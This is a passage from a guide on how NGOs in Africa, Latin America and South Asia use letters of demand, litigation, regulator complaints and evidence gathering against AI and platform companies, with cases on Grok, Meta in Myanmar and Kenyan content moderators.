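# Using letters of demand, lawsuits and regulator complaints to hold AI companies to account in Africa, Latin America and South Asia

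## Why small markets have little hold on AI companies, and what legal tools remain

Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in Africa, Latin America and South Asia have three main legal tools for changing what an AI company does. They can send it a letter of demand, take it to court, or complain about it to a regulator. Some of these companies make chatbots and image generators, as OpenAI does. Others run platforms, such as Facebook and TikTok, where software ranks posts and helps decide which ones to remove. A few collect biometric data, such as face or iris scans. Nearly all have their headquarters far from the three regions, and few earn much of their money there.

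A company that fears losing revenue or access in a country has a reason to comply there even before a judge rules. Lawyers and campaigners call this market leverage. Most countries in the three regions have little of it, which limits what an NGO can hope to get.

### What the markets are worth

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, offers the clearest measure because its annual report for 2023 breaks down Facebook's users and Meta's revenue by users' location.

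| Region | Monthly Facebook users, December 2023 | Revenue from users there, 2023 | Revenue per user, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Canada | 272 million (9%) | $61.2 billion (45%) | $227 |
| Europe, with Russia and Turkey | 408 million (13%) | $30.9 billion (23%) | $76 |
| Asia-Pacific | 1,367 million (45%) | $26.9 billion (20%) | $20 |
| Africa, Latin America and the Middle East | 1,018 million (33%) | $15.9 billion (12%) | $16 |

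About 78% of Facebook's users lived outside North America and Europe, and they brought in about 32% of the revenue. (The per-user figures run somewhat high everywhere, since Meta divides all its revenue, Instagram's included, by Facebook's users alone.)

A country with 10 million Facebook users would have brought Meta about $158 million in 2023, or 0.12% of its revenue, at the average per user for Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. The same number of users in the US and Canada brought in about $2.3 billion. A poor African country probably brings in less than its regional average, which also covers the Gulf states and Brazil. South Asia's figure is unclear because Meta groups the region with Japan and Australia. If changing a product would cost the company more than it earns in the country, stalling is cheaper.

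PPC Land's *Meta's ad business hits record $58B as AI drives conversion gains* (2026) gives a regional split of Meta's advertising revenue for the last quarter of 2025 that appears to follow the viewer's location. Asia-Pacific and the region covering Africa, Latin America and the Middle East together supplied about 31%, much as in 2023. Their share is larger in Meta's annual report, which sorts revenue by the advertiser's address. Of the $201 billion in revenue that Meta (2026) reported for 2025, a copy of the report's revenue note on edgar.tools (2026) puts 27% in Asia-Pacific and 11% in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. In 2023 advertisers in Asia-Pacific paid Meta $36.2 billion, some $9 billion more than Meta earned from users there, and much of the gap presumably comes from Asian firms advertising to people elsewhere. An Indian regulator has no hold over money that a Chinese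 exporter spends to reach shoppers in Ohio. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) again puts the share from advertisers in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East at 11% for the first quarter of 2026.

The gap between use and income is even wider for chatbot makers. India supplied 16% of the world's downloads of generative AI apps in 2025 but less than 1% of what users spent inside them, according to Rediff's *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (2026), which uses data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Mathrubhumi's *India tops in ChatGPT installs as app sees massive $2 billion global* (2025) gives India 13.7% of all installs of ChatGPT's mobile app to date and the US 10.3%, yet Americans accounted for over 38% of the app's revenue. These figures exclude web subscriptions and sales to businesses, which are unlikely to favour India.

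Some countries in the three regions, however, are large markets. *Top 15 countries by Facebook audience size, as of October 2025* (Mumanyi, 2026) puts India's audience at 403 million, twice the American figure, and Brazil's at 109 million. Meta paid $884 million in income tax in Brazil in 2025 and $652 million in India, compared with $567 million in Ireland, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Meta Platforms Reveals First Foreign Corporate Tax Bills* (2026). Companies do not readily leave countries like these. Intelpoint's *Nearly half of all global active Facebook users* puts Africa's Facebook audience at 291 million in January 2025, slightly more than Europe's, but dozens of separate governments have jurisdiction over parts of that audience, so no single one can threaten to withhold all of it.

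Small markets can also offer growth. India, Bangladesh and Nigeria added more Facebook users than any other countries in 2023, Meta reported, and the average price of an ad in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East rose 15% in the year to the end of 2025. A company planning ten years ahead may therefore care more about Nigeria than you would expect from this year's accounts. For now, though, Meta's attention is elsewhere. When it warned investors in January 2026 about legal and regulatory trouble that could significantly affect its results, it was referring to the EU and the United States, PPC Land reported.

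### No office, foreign terms and weak moderation

Low revenue would matter less if the company were easy to reach, but often it is not. Mercy Mutemi, a Nairobi lawyer, represents former content moderators (workers who review posts and images against a platform's rules) in suits against Meta. She told the journalist Isobel Cockerell that Meta, TikTok and OpenAI have no registered office in Kenya. Kenya instead has outsourcing firms, such as Sama and Majorel, that employ moderators or data workers for a platform or AI company. Mutemi thinks these firms exist to shield the client from liability. She represents one side, however, and cost is a simpler motive. Paul Barrett of New York University, who also criticises the arrangement, notes that outsourcing saves Meta an enormous amount of money (Barrett (2025), in *How Lawsuits In Kenya Seek to Hold Meta Accountable for the Harm*).

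Whatever a company's reason for having no local office, a claimant must arrange service abroad, the formal delivery of court papers to a defendant in another country. The claimant must then persuade the court that it has jurisdiction, meaning the power to hear a case against that defendant. Even a claimant who wins may struggle to collect, since the company may keep no money or property in the country for the court to seize.

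Terms of service, the contract a user accepts on signing up, add another obstacle. Companies commonly write into them that disputes must be decided under the law, and in the courts, of the company's home state. A right to sue in California is almost no use to a schoolteacher in Dhaka. But such a clause binds only people who accepted it, so it doesn't cover a woman whose photograph a stranger fed into an image generator. Many courts also refuse to enforce it against consumers or where constitutional rights are at stake.

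*Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 specialists who build or study tools for detecting harmful content in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. It describes automated systems designed around English that fail on languages with a different grammar. For example, the software trims a Tamil word common in sexual harassment to a root meaning "sprout" and lets the post through. The failure is due partly to a lack of data and partly to money. An interviewee who had worked at Meta said that the trust and safety team "prioritized the US" because most revenue came from Western markets. The sample is small, and only four of the 22 worked in trust and safety at large companies, so the interviews are testimony about priorities and don't measure them. The testimony does fit a 2021 press figure cited in the paper, according to which Meta spent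 87% of its misinformation budget on the United States, home to about 10% of its users.

Where moderation is weak, NGOs have more harm to complain about, and the platform's own reporting button is less likely to deal with it. As a result, users in Nairobi turn to lawyers for problems that a user in Ohio might settle with a few clicks.

### The three tools

A letter of demand is a formal letter in which the sender states a legal wrong, what the company must do about it and by when, usually with a threat to sue. No court or regulator rules on it, and the sender cannot force the company to act or even reply. But after receiving the letter, the company can hardly claim that it did not know about the alleged wrong. A letter is also cheap, since it takes a lawyer only a few hours, and some NGOs write their own. The drawback is that it warns the company, which can then prepare its defence before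 anyone files a case.

NGOs that go to court mostly bring strategic litigation, lawsuits they choose and run to change a rule or practice for many people, beyond the claimant's own remedy. In these regions it commonly takes two forms. A constitutional petition is a lawsuit alleging a breach of rights in the constitution. Public interest litigation is a suit that a person or group may bring for others without having suffered the harm themselves. Courts otherwise insist on standing, the right to bring a particular case. A judge can order a company to stop a practice, delete data or pay damages, and can issue an interim order, which applies until the court decides the case. Lawsuits are slow and expensive. Filing fees are often modest, but lawyers, expert witnesses and serving court papers abroad are not, and a case against a foreign company can spend years on jurisdiction before the court considers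 the harm. In many countries the loser must also pay part of the winner's costs. Judges sometimes waive that rule in public interest cases, but an NGO with a small budget cannot count on a waiver.

A complainant can ask a regulator to investigate an AI company. This is most often the data protection authority, which enforces a country's law on personal data, though consumer and competition agencies have also taken up such cases. The regulator decides whether to investigate. If it does, it can usually demand documents from the company, which an NGO cannot do alone, and depending on the statute it may order the company to stop using data, delete it or pay a fine. Filing is normally free and needs no lawyer, but the complainant loses control of the case. The regulator may shelve it, settle on terms the complainant dislikes or take years over it, and the company can usually appeal to the courts.

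These tools can be combined. NGOs often send a letter of demand before suing or complaining to a regulator, and a regulator's findings can later serve as evidence in court.

### What counts as a result, and who caused it

Campaigners tend to announce victory at different points, some when a court accepts the case and others when the product changes. It helps to separate six outcomes:

1. No reply.
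2. A reply: the company refuses, explains or promises, but carries on as before.
3. A local fix: the company changes something only for users in one country or group of countries.
4. A worldwide fix: the company changes it for all users.
5. Money paid, as a fine, damages or a settlement.
6. A binding precedent or rule, which lower courts or a whole industry must then follow.

The order is rough, and one case can produce several of these outcomes. A company may pay a fine and change nothing, or lose on a point of law that helps only the next claimant. In July 2021 a California judge approved an $85 million settlement between Meta and more than 10,000 US-based moderators who said their work had caused them psychological injury. According to Barrett, the company also agreed to safer working conditions, including counselling, and admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement therefore produced a payment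 and a local fix but no precedent. Meta has fought comparable claims by moderators in Kenya.

Barrett points to the prospect of heavier press coverage in the United States to explain why Meta settled one case and fought the other. The size of American class actions, in which thousands of people claim damages at once, would also explain it, and no public evidence settles the question. In almost every case in this field, it is similarly hard to tell why a company acted. When a company changes its product while an NGO's lawsuit is pending, the NGO takes the credit, but the company may also have faced bad press and questions from a regulator in Brussels, and its engineers may have planned the change anyway. When users made sexualised images of real people with the chatbot Grok in early 2026, its maker xAI faced pressure from several countries at once.

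The best evidence of why a company made a change is a statement from the company itself. PPC Land reports, for example, that Meta agreed with the European Commission, the EU's executive body, on changes to the less personalised ads it offers in the EU, which leaves little doubt about who obtained them. The next best evidence is where the change applies. If a feature disappears only in the country whose court ordered its removal, the order is very likely the reason. Timing and wording also carry some weight, for instance when, a few days before a hearing, a company adopts the exact measure a claimant asked for. A worldwide fix helps the most people but usually comes with none of this evidence, so it is the outcome for which an NGO in a small market can least easily prove it was responsible.

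### The same powers in a censor's hands

Some defenders of free expression oppose strengthening these tools. Courts and regulators in many of these countries are not independent, so a government could use its power to make platforms remove incitement to make them remove journalists' reports too. In June 2021, for example, the Nigerian government suspended Twitter two days after the platform deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari. It lifted the ban seven months later, saying that the company had agreed, among other things, to set up a legal entity in the country, which NGOs also ask for when they want somebody to sue.

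Moderation systems that understand a language badly miss harmful posts and also remove legitimate ones. Shahid and colleagues note that platforms have wrongly removed Tamil news articles and hidden Arabic posts about Palestine. If a legal threat pushes a company to remove more content with the same poor tools, it will probably make more of these mistakes too.

The objection is strong against demands that a platform take down a category of speech. It is much weaker when an NGO wants a company to delete iris scans or pay for a moderator's medical care, because neither silences critics of the government. Demands about process, such as hiring reviewers who read Swahili or giving users a working appeal, fall in between. They could reduce wrongful removals as well as harmful posts. Jurisdiction is a harder problem, because once a court has held that it can hear claims against a foreign platform,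 a minister who wants a satirical post removed can rely on that ruling as easily as a victim of incitement can.

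## Gathering evidence when the company holds the records abroad

An NGO needs proof of what the company did whether it sends a letter of demand, sues or complains to a regulator, and the best proof is usually on the company's servers in another country. Victims can provide some evidence for free. Getting the rest takes money, time or somebody willing to take a risk, so it makes sense to exhaust the easier sources first.

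### Victims' records and screenshots

A screenshot on its own is weak evidence because anyone can fake one. It is much stronger if the person who takes it also notes the full web address, the account's name and identification number, the date and time, and the posts around it, and saves the page to a public archive such as the Wayback Machine. The NGO should keep the original file unchanged and record its hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits it. Indian and Kenyan courts also want a certificate from whoever made the copy, describing the device and the method. The certificate takes ten minutes to write on the day of the copy, but it may be impossible to write three years later.

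Victims should save a post before they report it, because a successful report removes the public copy. In 2018 Facebook deleted 477 pages, many of which Myanmar's army had secretly run to stir up hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. After that, anyone who had not saved the posts had to ask Facebook for them.

A dated complaint also helps to prove what the company knew, as does the company's reply or silence. Amnesty International (2022) concluded that Facebook had ignored repeated warnings about Myanmar, some of which activists delivered in person at its California headquarters.

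Opponents will attack the way an NGO collected its material. Myanmar's lawyers did so at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, where The Gambia accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya. According to Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026), they argued that a report carries no weight merely because the UN or an NGO wrote it, and that judges should look at its source, method, quality and access to the facts. The judges still gave considerable weight to witness statements and six reports from the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that collects evidence of crimes there. On its page *ICJ*, the Mechanism credits its demanding method. A small NGO can't match the Mechanism's staff, but it can record who collected each item, how, and what they couldn't check.

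### Tests of the product

An NGO can also test the product and record what happens. Facebook's advertising system suits this well because Facebook reviews each ad before it runs and tells the buyer whether it was approved.

In June 2022, shortly before Kenya's general election, the campaign group Global Witness submitted 10 ads in English and 10 in Swahili to Facebook, VOA Zimbabwe reported. It ran the test with Foxglove, a British legal NGO. The ads called for rape and beheadings and compared people to donkeys and goats. Facebook approved the Swahili ads but at first rejected some of the English ones for profanity and bad grammar, according to the Associated Press report in WHYY's *In a 3rd test, Facebook still fails to block hate speech*. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook, Kenya, and the threat of political violence* confirms that Facebook eventually approved all 20. The testers withdrew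 the ads before any user saw them.

An earlier test in Ethiopia is more useful to a lawyer because it continued after Meta had been told of the first results, so the company could not claim that it had not been warned. Global Witness submitted 12 ads calling for the murder of Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayan people, and Facebook approved them. When told, Meta said that the ads should not have been approved and pointed to its work on detecting hate speech in Amharic, The Independent reported. A week later the group submitted two more ads in Amharic, and Facebook approved those too.

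Neither test measured how much hate speech gets through. The testers wrote only a handful of ads, and Meta can reply that it also checks ads after they start running. The results are also more than four years old. In May 2024, during India's election, the campaign groups Ekō and India Civil Watch International submitted 22 inflammatory ads, and Meta approved 14 of them. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* later tracked more than 600 hateful posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok. These were ordinary posts, which get no review before they appear. Facebook deleted about half of those on its platform during the study, and most of the rest stayed up even after Human Rights Myanmar reported them and appealed. Deleting half the posts is better than approving every ad, but the two kinds of test are too different to show a trend. Anyone going to court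 now should run a fresh test.

A good test is easy to repeat. The NGO should set the wording and number of attempts in advance, include a second language for comparison, keep every notice from the company, and repeat the test after the company promises a fix. With a chatbot or an image generator such as Grok, it should save the exact request, the model's version and the output, and repeat each request several times because the answers vary. Some tests are off limits because producing a sexual image of a child is a crime in most countries, whatever the tester's purpose.

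### Freedom of information requests

Freedom of information laws mostly cover public bodies, so requests rarely produce a company's internal files. They can produce the government's records of its dealings with the company, including contracts, correspondence, licence applications and accuracy figures supplied by the vendor. In 2022 Delhi Police, answering a request from the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian NGO, disclosed that it treated any facial recognition match above 80% similarity as positive. Officials have 30 days to answer in India and 21 in Kenya, but they often miss the deadline in both countries.

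South Africa's access to information act and Kenya's constitution let people demand information from private bodies if they need it to exercise or protect a right. A foreign company with no local office may reply that the law does not apply to it, but the request costs little and a refusal is useful in a later complaint.

### Leaked documents

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook until May 2021, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the press and the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. Outsiders had complained for years about Facebook's conduct in poorer countries, and her documents added evidence of what its staff knew.

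Leaked Facebook documents are the source of the figure that 87% of the company's misinformation budget went to the United States. They also describe a 2019 experiment in which a Facebook researcher opened an account as a user in Kerala, in southern India, and followed the site's recommendations. Within three weeks the feed had filled with hatred and images of corpses. Others show that Facebook lacked automated detection of hate speech in major languages of countries it had ranked among the most dangerous, including Ethiopia.

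In a lawsuit, leaked papers like Facebook's are most useful for proving what the company knew. A claimant who must show that the company foresaw a harm can quote its employees. The papers don't show that a particular post reached a particular attacker, and they stop in 2021. Facebook also complained that the selection was misleading and that some papers recorded only the views of individual staff. A judge may want a witness to confirm that the papers are genuine, and the company may claim that some are confidential legal advice. An NGO is safer quoting copies that newspapers have already published than storing the originals. The papers also name internal studies and teams, and a lawyer who can ask for a study by its title is harder to accuse of fishing for evidence.

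### Requests for personal data

Data protection laws give people a right to see what an organisation holds about them. Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out this right, and the organisation must reply within a month, or three if the case is complex. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) describes how five African workers used this right to obtain their own employment papers from outsourcing firms. The research team included the Swiss NGO PersonalData.IO and officials of the African Content Moderators Union.

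Three workers in Kenya asked Teleperformance, which had absorbed Majorel, for their personal data, and two in Nigeria asked Sama for theirs. They argued that the GDPR applied because Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, Sama has offices in the Netherlands, and personal data flows between Africa and Europe. Both firms first replied that Kenyan law governed the requests. After the workers insisted, both sent at least part of the data they held.

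The legal argument is weaker than that result suggests. The GDPR applies to data handled "in the context of the activities" of a European office, wherever the person concerned lives. Sending data to Europe doesn't meet that test on its own, and a firm could argue that a Kenyan subsidiary handled its staff files with no European involvement. The firms gave way without a ruling from any court or regulator, so another firm may refuse.

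Each worker first asked whether the firm held data about them, then sent a longer request listing the categories of data they wanted. They followed up as many as three times between November 2024 and March 2025. Sama accepted requests by email. Teleperformance required an online form that could not handle two kinds of request at once. It sent its answers from a no-reply address, and in one case it supplied a broken link.

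| Worker | Firm | Contract received | Non-disclosure agreement received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teleperformance | Appointment letter | No |
| 2 | Teleperformance | None | No |
| 3 | Teleperformance | Contract and offer letter | No |
| 4 | Sama | Contract and offer letter | Yes, but complete only after a second request |
| 5 | Sama | Contract | Yes |

Teleperformance also sent a link to payslips. Two of the three workers had lost their logins when they left, and the third could open the payslips but not download them. The firm told one worker that it keeps employment data for five years, as Kenyan law requires. It told another that it deletes appraisals, attendance records, camera footage and system logs once an account has been inactive for 12 or 20 months. Sama sent far more, in four folders, but removed a performance rating from one worker's file and left out a page of the non-disclosure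 agreement. After up to three follow-ups, only one of the five workers received more information.

The contracts are still revealing. Teleperformance hired one moderator as a "Swahili customer service representative grade A", at 30,000 Kenyan shillings (about $230) a month, after telling the worker that the job was translation. Sama supplied only one description of duties, which did not use the words "content moderation" or warn about traumatic material. Sama renewed one contract for a single week. Both firms tied bonuses to targets that the contracts did not specify.

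The firms would find it hard to dispute these papers because they produced them. The papers can prove a worker's job title and terms of employment, and that the written terms contained no warning. They cannot prove what images a worker saw, whether those images caused an illness, or how much control Meta or TikTok had over the work. Missing payslips also make it harder to prove unpaid bonuses. Five people, all of whom had already spoken publicly about their working conditions, can't represent a whole industry. Tighanimine and colleagues call their study a proof of concept.

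Other workers can make the same kind of access request, and should probably do so while they still have a login. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, counted 17 major outsourcing firms across 43 African countries, mostly serving North American and European clients. Having a European client ties a firm to the GDPR less strongly than having a European office, so a requester should check where the firm itself operates. Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil have their own rights of access. A letter that cites both the local law and the GDPR gives the firm little reason to argue over which one applies. Users of a platform or chatbot can send the same kind of request.

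### Court-ordered disclosure in the United States

A data request reaches only the requester's own data. To get the company's other records, a litigant abroad can use section 1782 of title 28 of the United States Code, which lets a US federal court order a person or company in its district to produce documents or testify for use before "a foreign or international tribunal". Any "interested person" may apply, including a party to a lawsuit in Nairobi or Dhaka. The US Supreme Court held in *Intel v. AMD* (2004) that the foreign case need not have begun, as long as it is reasonably contemplated. The applicant in that case had only filed a complaint with a regulator, the European Commission.

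The judge still has a choice, and considers four matters:

- whether the company is a party to the foreign case, since the foreign court could then order disclosure itself;
- whether the foreign court would welcome the evidence;
- whether the applicant is trying to get round the foreign court's own limits on evidence;
- whether the request is too broad or burdensome.

An NGO already suing Meta in Kenya may therefore be told to ask the Kenyan judge for the evidence. Its best answer is that Meta denies the Kenyan judge has any power over it.

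The Gambia tried this route in June 2020. It asked for the posts and messages behind the accounts that Facebook had deleted in Myanmar, the files of Facebook's own investigation, and a company witness to question. A magistrate judge granted most of this in September 2021 but refused the witness. Facebook objected, and in December 2021 the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Republic of The Gambia v. Facebook, Inc* (2021) that the company could not hand over private content. The court relied on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which bars a provider from disclosing messages that it stores "for purposes of backup protection". The Gambia argued that a copy cannot be a backup once the original is gone. Judge James Boasberg disagreed, partly because a provider could otherwise remove users' privacy by closing their accounts. Mealey's (2022) reported that he refused to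 reconsider in March 2022.

The Gambia still obtained some evidence from Facebook. The company agreed during the case to produce the public posts and the technical data attached to them. By the end of 2021, it had also given about 1.5 million pages to the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar. The Mechanism's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) tied 43 Facebook pages to the army. According to Dawn, these pages shared administrators and posted from internet addresses that the military used. Outsiders can't see who runs a page or which addresses it posts from, so the proof presumably came from Facebook's own records. In TRT World's *'Most comprehensive genocide case ever'* (2026), a member of The Gambia's delegation said that a senior Meta executive had also supplied a sworn statement confirming that the company removed the army chief's page for promoting hatred and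 violence.

On 19 November 2026 the ICJ found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. Solomon (2026) recounts in *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?* that the court treated the army's Facebook campaign as circumstantial evidence of intent. It rejected by fourteen votes to one the claim that the posts were direct incitement to genocide. The posts supported a case built on killings and burned villages, and would not have been enough on their own. The ICJ had no jurisdiction over Meta.

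NGOs have less money than a state and should ask instead for a company's own staffing figures, risk assessments and internal studies, which a claimant needs to prove negligence. The 1986 act protects the contents of users' communications but does not cover these records. It also allows disclosure with the consent of the sender or a recipient, so a victim who received threats can consent to their release. The Gambia's fight over private messages took 21 months. A request for a short list of named internal documents could go faster, though the company will still resist and the NGO will need an American lawyer, perhaps one who works for free.

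### Protecting the people who talk

Gathering evidence this way can put the workers who help at risk. Sama's non-disclosure agreements, as Tighanimine and colleagues describe them, cover information about employees as well as business secrets, last for five years after the job ends and let the company seek a court order against a worker who breaks them. A lawyer should read the agreement before the NGO interviews anyone. Workers usually face less risk describing their own hours, pay and health than disclosing a client's moderation rules. They should not copy files when they leave if a data request or court order could obtain the same papers. Where the law protects reports to an authority, workers should report there before talking to a journalist. South Africa's Protected Disclosures Act overrides contracts that forbid such reports. The SEC accepts tips from abroad and prohibits companies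 from using confidentiality agreements to block them, but American protection against dismissal for whistleblowing generally does not extend to workers overseas.

Outsourcing firms recruit moderators across borders for their languages, and a foreign worker who is fired can also lose a work permit tied to the employer. Sama's files on the two workers in Nigeria included Kenyan work permits and alien identity cards. An NGO should pay for immigration advice before such a worker signs anything, and where possible rely on witnesses who are citizens or have already gone home. It can also take a sworn statement early and ask the court to hear the witness by video. Members of the moderators' union told Pidoux and colleagues that they lost their jobs because of their activism, but retaliation is hard to prove when a three-month contract can be left to expire.

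A company may also ask the court to bar a witness from speaking publicly, as Meta did with Daniel Motaung, a former Sama moderator who sued it in Kenya. Judges are more likely to agree if a claimant has discussed confidential evidence in public. The NGO can have its own staff handle the press, limit public statements to what is already in the court file, and request pseudonyms or a closed hearing when it files the case. Drafting a free-expression reply before filing also helps, because a court may hear a gag request within days.

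## Writing a letter of demand, and what follows if it is ignored

Once an NGO has its evidence, it can send the company a letter of demand. The company is free to ignore the letter, so the letter matters mostly for how a judge later views it.

### What the letter does in law

A letter of demand establishes when the company learned of a wrong, which can decide whether it is liable at all. Many countries protect a platform from liability for its users' posts until it learns of them. To keep this protection in South Africa, a hosting company must remove unlawful material quickly after it receives a takedown notice. The country's Film and Publication Board, which classifies films and deals with illegal content online, sent about 17 such notices in a year, and companies mostly complied, according to Daily Maverick (2025).

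A takedown notice suits a post with a web address, but not a product feature that can make a new harmful image every few seconds. *Social media service provider liability for unlawful communications* (Hlatswayo, 2025) describes South Africa's statutes on the subject as fragmented and their mechanisms as "limited and reactive". An NGO that wants a company to switch off a feature will therefore probably rely on constitutional rights or the law of negligence. In such a claim, the letter helps to show that the company could foresee more harm and carried on.

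The letter also sets a deadline, because without one the company can always claim that it was still looking into the matter. Some courts require the claimant to send a demand before suing. Kenya's civil procedure rules list a demand among the documents that a claimant files with an ordinary suit. Daniel Motaung's lawyers wrote to Meta and Sama before suing them there in 2022. Even where no rule requires a letter, a claimant who sues without warning may have to bear their own legal costs if the company concedes immediately.

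Finally, the letter can support a claim of urgency. South Africa's High Court hears a case ahead of others only if the applicant explains why an ordinary hearing would come too late. A short deadline in the letter, followed by a prompt filing, makes that explanation easy to believe, and a delay can defeat it. Judge Wright (2025) called the urgency in one case "self created" and struck it off the Johannesburg court's urgent list, after the other side objected that the applicants had waited more than two months to file.

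### Equivalents in India, Brazil and Colombia

| Country | Document | When the sender must use it | Time to reply | If nobody replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Letter of demand | Before a small claims case | 14 days in small claims, otherwise the sender decides | The sender can sue |
| India | Legal notice | Before an ordinary civil suit against the government | Two months for the government, otherwise the sender decides | The sender can sue |
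| Brazil | Extrajudicial notice | Rarely | The sender decides | A platform may owe damages for a post it leaves up |
| Colombia | Petition under the constitution | Never, but anyone may | 15 working days, or 10 for documents | A judge can order a reply |

An NGO's legal notice has little force against a platform in India. The Supreme Court held in *Shreya Singhal* (2015) that a platform loses its protection from liability for users' posts only if it ignores a court order or a government notification. Intimate images are a partial exception. Rules from 2021 gave platforms 24 hours to remove them after a complaint from the person shown or someone acting for them, and the government has since shortened the period. NGOs mostly bring constitutional petitions, which do not require the two months' notice to the government, although judges generally expect the petitioner to have asked the authority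 first.

A Brazilian sender can have a public registry office deliver the notice and certify its text and date, which settles whether the company received it. Private notices have carried much more legal weight since June 2025, when the Supreme Federal Court held that a platform can owe damages for leaving up most kinds of unlawful post after receiving one. For defamation and insult, liability still depends on a court order. The ruling concerns what users post, so it may not cover a picture made by the company's own chatbot, but the company also has a weaker claim to a host's legal protection for such a picture.

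Of the four countries, only Colombia gives the sender a general right to an answer. Article 23 of its constitution guarantees the right of petition, and a 2015 law extends it to private organisations when the petitioner needs it to protect a fundamental right. If the organisation does not reply, the petitioner can bring a *tutela*, a fast constitutional claim that needs no lawyer and that a judge must decide within ten days. The judge can order a clear reply on the substance, but the organisation can still refuse the request. Petitions are therefore better for getting information, such as how many people review posts in Spanish, than for changing a product. A company with no office in Colombia may also ignore the order.

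### Moxii Africa's letters over Grok

In January 2026 Moxii Africa, a South African NGO formerly called Media Monitoring Africa, sent letters of demand over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Users were telling Grok to "undress" real people, including children, in photographs. Bird set out the NGO's case in the press in *Grok's undress feature violates South Africans' rights, and must be stopped now*.

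Moxii sent letters to the legal representatives of X Corp, to the ministers responsible for communications, for justice, and for women, children and people with disabilities, to the Film and Publication Board, and to Icasa, the communications regulator. It asked X to disable the undressing feature and any other feature that let users create and share sexual images of children or of adults who had not consented. It asked the ministers and regulators to make sure X did so. Bird's article demands action "immediately" but gives no date.

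The letters relied on four rights in the South African constitution: dignity, privacy, bodily and psychological integrity, and children's protection from abuse and degradation. They also cited offences under three statutes:

- disclosing an intimate image without consent, under the Cybercrimes Act;
- creating or possessing child sexual abuse material, or helping somebody to do so, under the Films and Publications Act;
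- harmfully disclosing a sexual image of a person, real or simulated, and showing such material to children, under the sexual offences legislation.

X could answer the criminal points by blaming the user who typed the request. Emma Sadleir, a South African media lawyer, questions that defence in an interview with Le Roux in *Musk's Frankenstein is coming for your digital dignity*. She says that someone who alters a picture in Photoshop then has to decide whether to share it, whereas Grok publishes the result automatically. A letter strengthens her point because it warns X of the harm, and South African criminal law treats a person who foresees a result and carries on regardless as having intended it. No court has tested the argument against X.

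No reply from X has become public, though it may have replied privately. The ministers and regulators have not published an answer either, and there is no sign that Moxii has sued. The Media Online's *AI deepfake abuse on X sparks global scrutiny over platform safety* (2026) mentioned the letter on 2 February without reporting any answer. Moxii Africa's own list, *Cases & Outcomes*, has an entry on Grok dated 16 January but none for a lawsuit over it.

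X had by then announced that Grok would stop editing photos of real people into revealing clothing in places where this is illegal. Bird's article about the letters credits the announcement to the threat of large fines and public outrage, so the letters did not cause it. X did not make clear whether South Africa was one of those places, although Moxii's list of offences is a good argument that it should be. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported in June 2026 that the problem persisted.

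X had little to fear from Moxii. In November 2022 it had dismissed nearly all the staff of its only African office, in Accra, so South Africans had nobody nearby to pursue. X behaves differently towards authorities that can penalise it. When India's IT ministry wrote on 2 January with a 72-hour deadline, later extended, X replied that it would comply with Indian law, according to a report carried by LexisNexis. In South Africa, TechCentral's *X and xAI escape a payout in South Africa's media inquiry* (2026) reported that X and its sister company xAI appealed against remedies the Competition Commission had imposed on a different matter, then dropped the appeals in a settlement.

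For that reason, the letters to officials may have been more useful. South African courts can review an official's unreasonable delay in making a decision the law requires. Moxii could still ask for such a review, and would need its January letter to show when the delay began.

### The Myanmar organisations' letter to Mark Zuckerberg

In April 2018 six Myanmar organisations wrote a letter that cited no law and threatened no lawsuit, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, answered within days. Zuckerberg had told the news site Vox that Facebook's systems had detected and stopped chain messages that spread on Facebook Messenger in Myanmar in September 2017. Some of the messages warned Buddhists of an attack by Muslims, and others warned Muslims of an attack by Buddhists.

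The organisations, which included the technology centre Phandeeyar, replied in an open letter on 5 April that they had found the messages themselves and emailed them to Facebook. By the time they emailed, the messages had been circulating for three days. People in Myanmar could not report them through Messenger, and Facebook's staff had not noticed the pattern. The organisations asked Facebook to moderate more, be more open about its moderation and work properly with local groups.

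Zuckerberg apologised by email for not making the organisations' role clear. He wrote that Facebook had added dozens of Burmese-speaking reviewers and was making it easier to report conversations in Messenger. The organisations answered that this was not enough. In May 2018 Facebook introduced the new reporting tools to Messenger users generally. By August it had about 60 people reviewing posts in Burmese and planned to have 100 by the end of the year.

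It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. Zuckerberg said the reviewers had already been hired and the Messenger change was already under way. In March, UN investigators had publicly blamed Facebook for its role in Myanmar, and Zuckerberg was due to testify before the US Senate on 10 April, five days after the letter. The organisations certainly prompted the apology, but the reporting tools and the reviewers probably resulted more from the combined pressure, including the letter.

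Still, the organisations had two advantages over Moxii. They had their own emails to contradict a specific public statement by the chief executive, and they wrote in the week when that statement could embarrass him most.

### The Digital Law Company's case against Meta

In July 2025, Meta did not act on a letter of demand from the Digital Law Company, a private South African firm led by Sadleir, and the firm obtained a court order within days. A school in Centurion, near Pretoria, had called the firm about anonymous Instagram and WhatsApp accounts that were posting sexual images of schoolchildren, often with their names, schools and grades. Some accounts gained 20,000 followers within hours. When repeated reports to Meta had no effect, the firm sent its letter and then filed an urgent court application.

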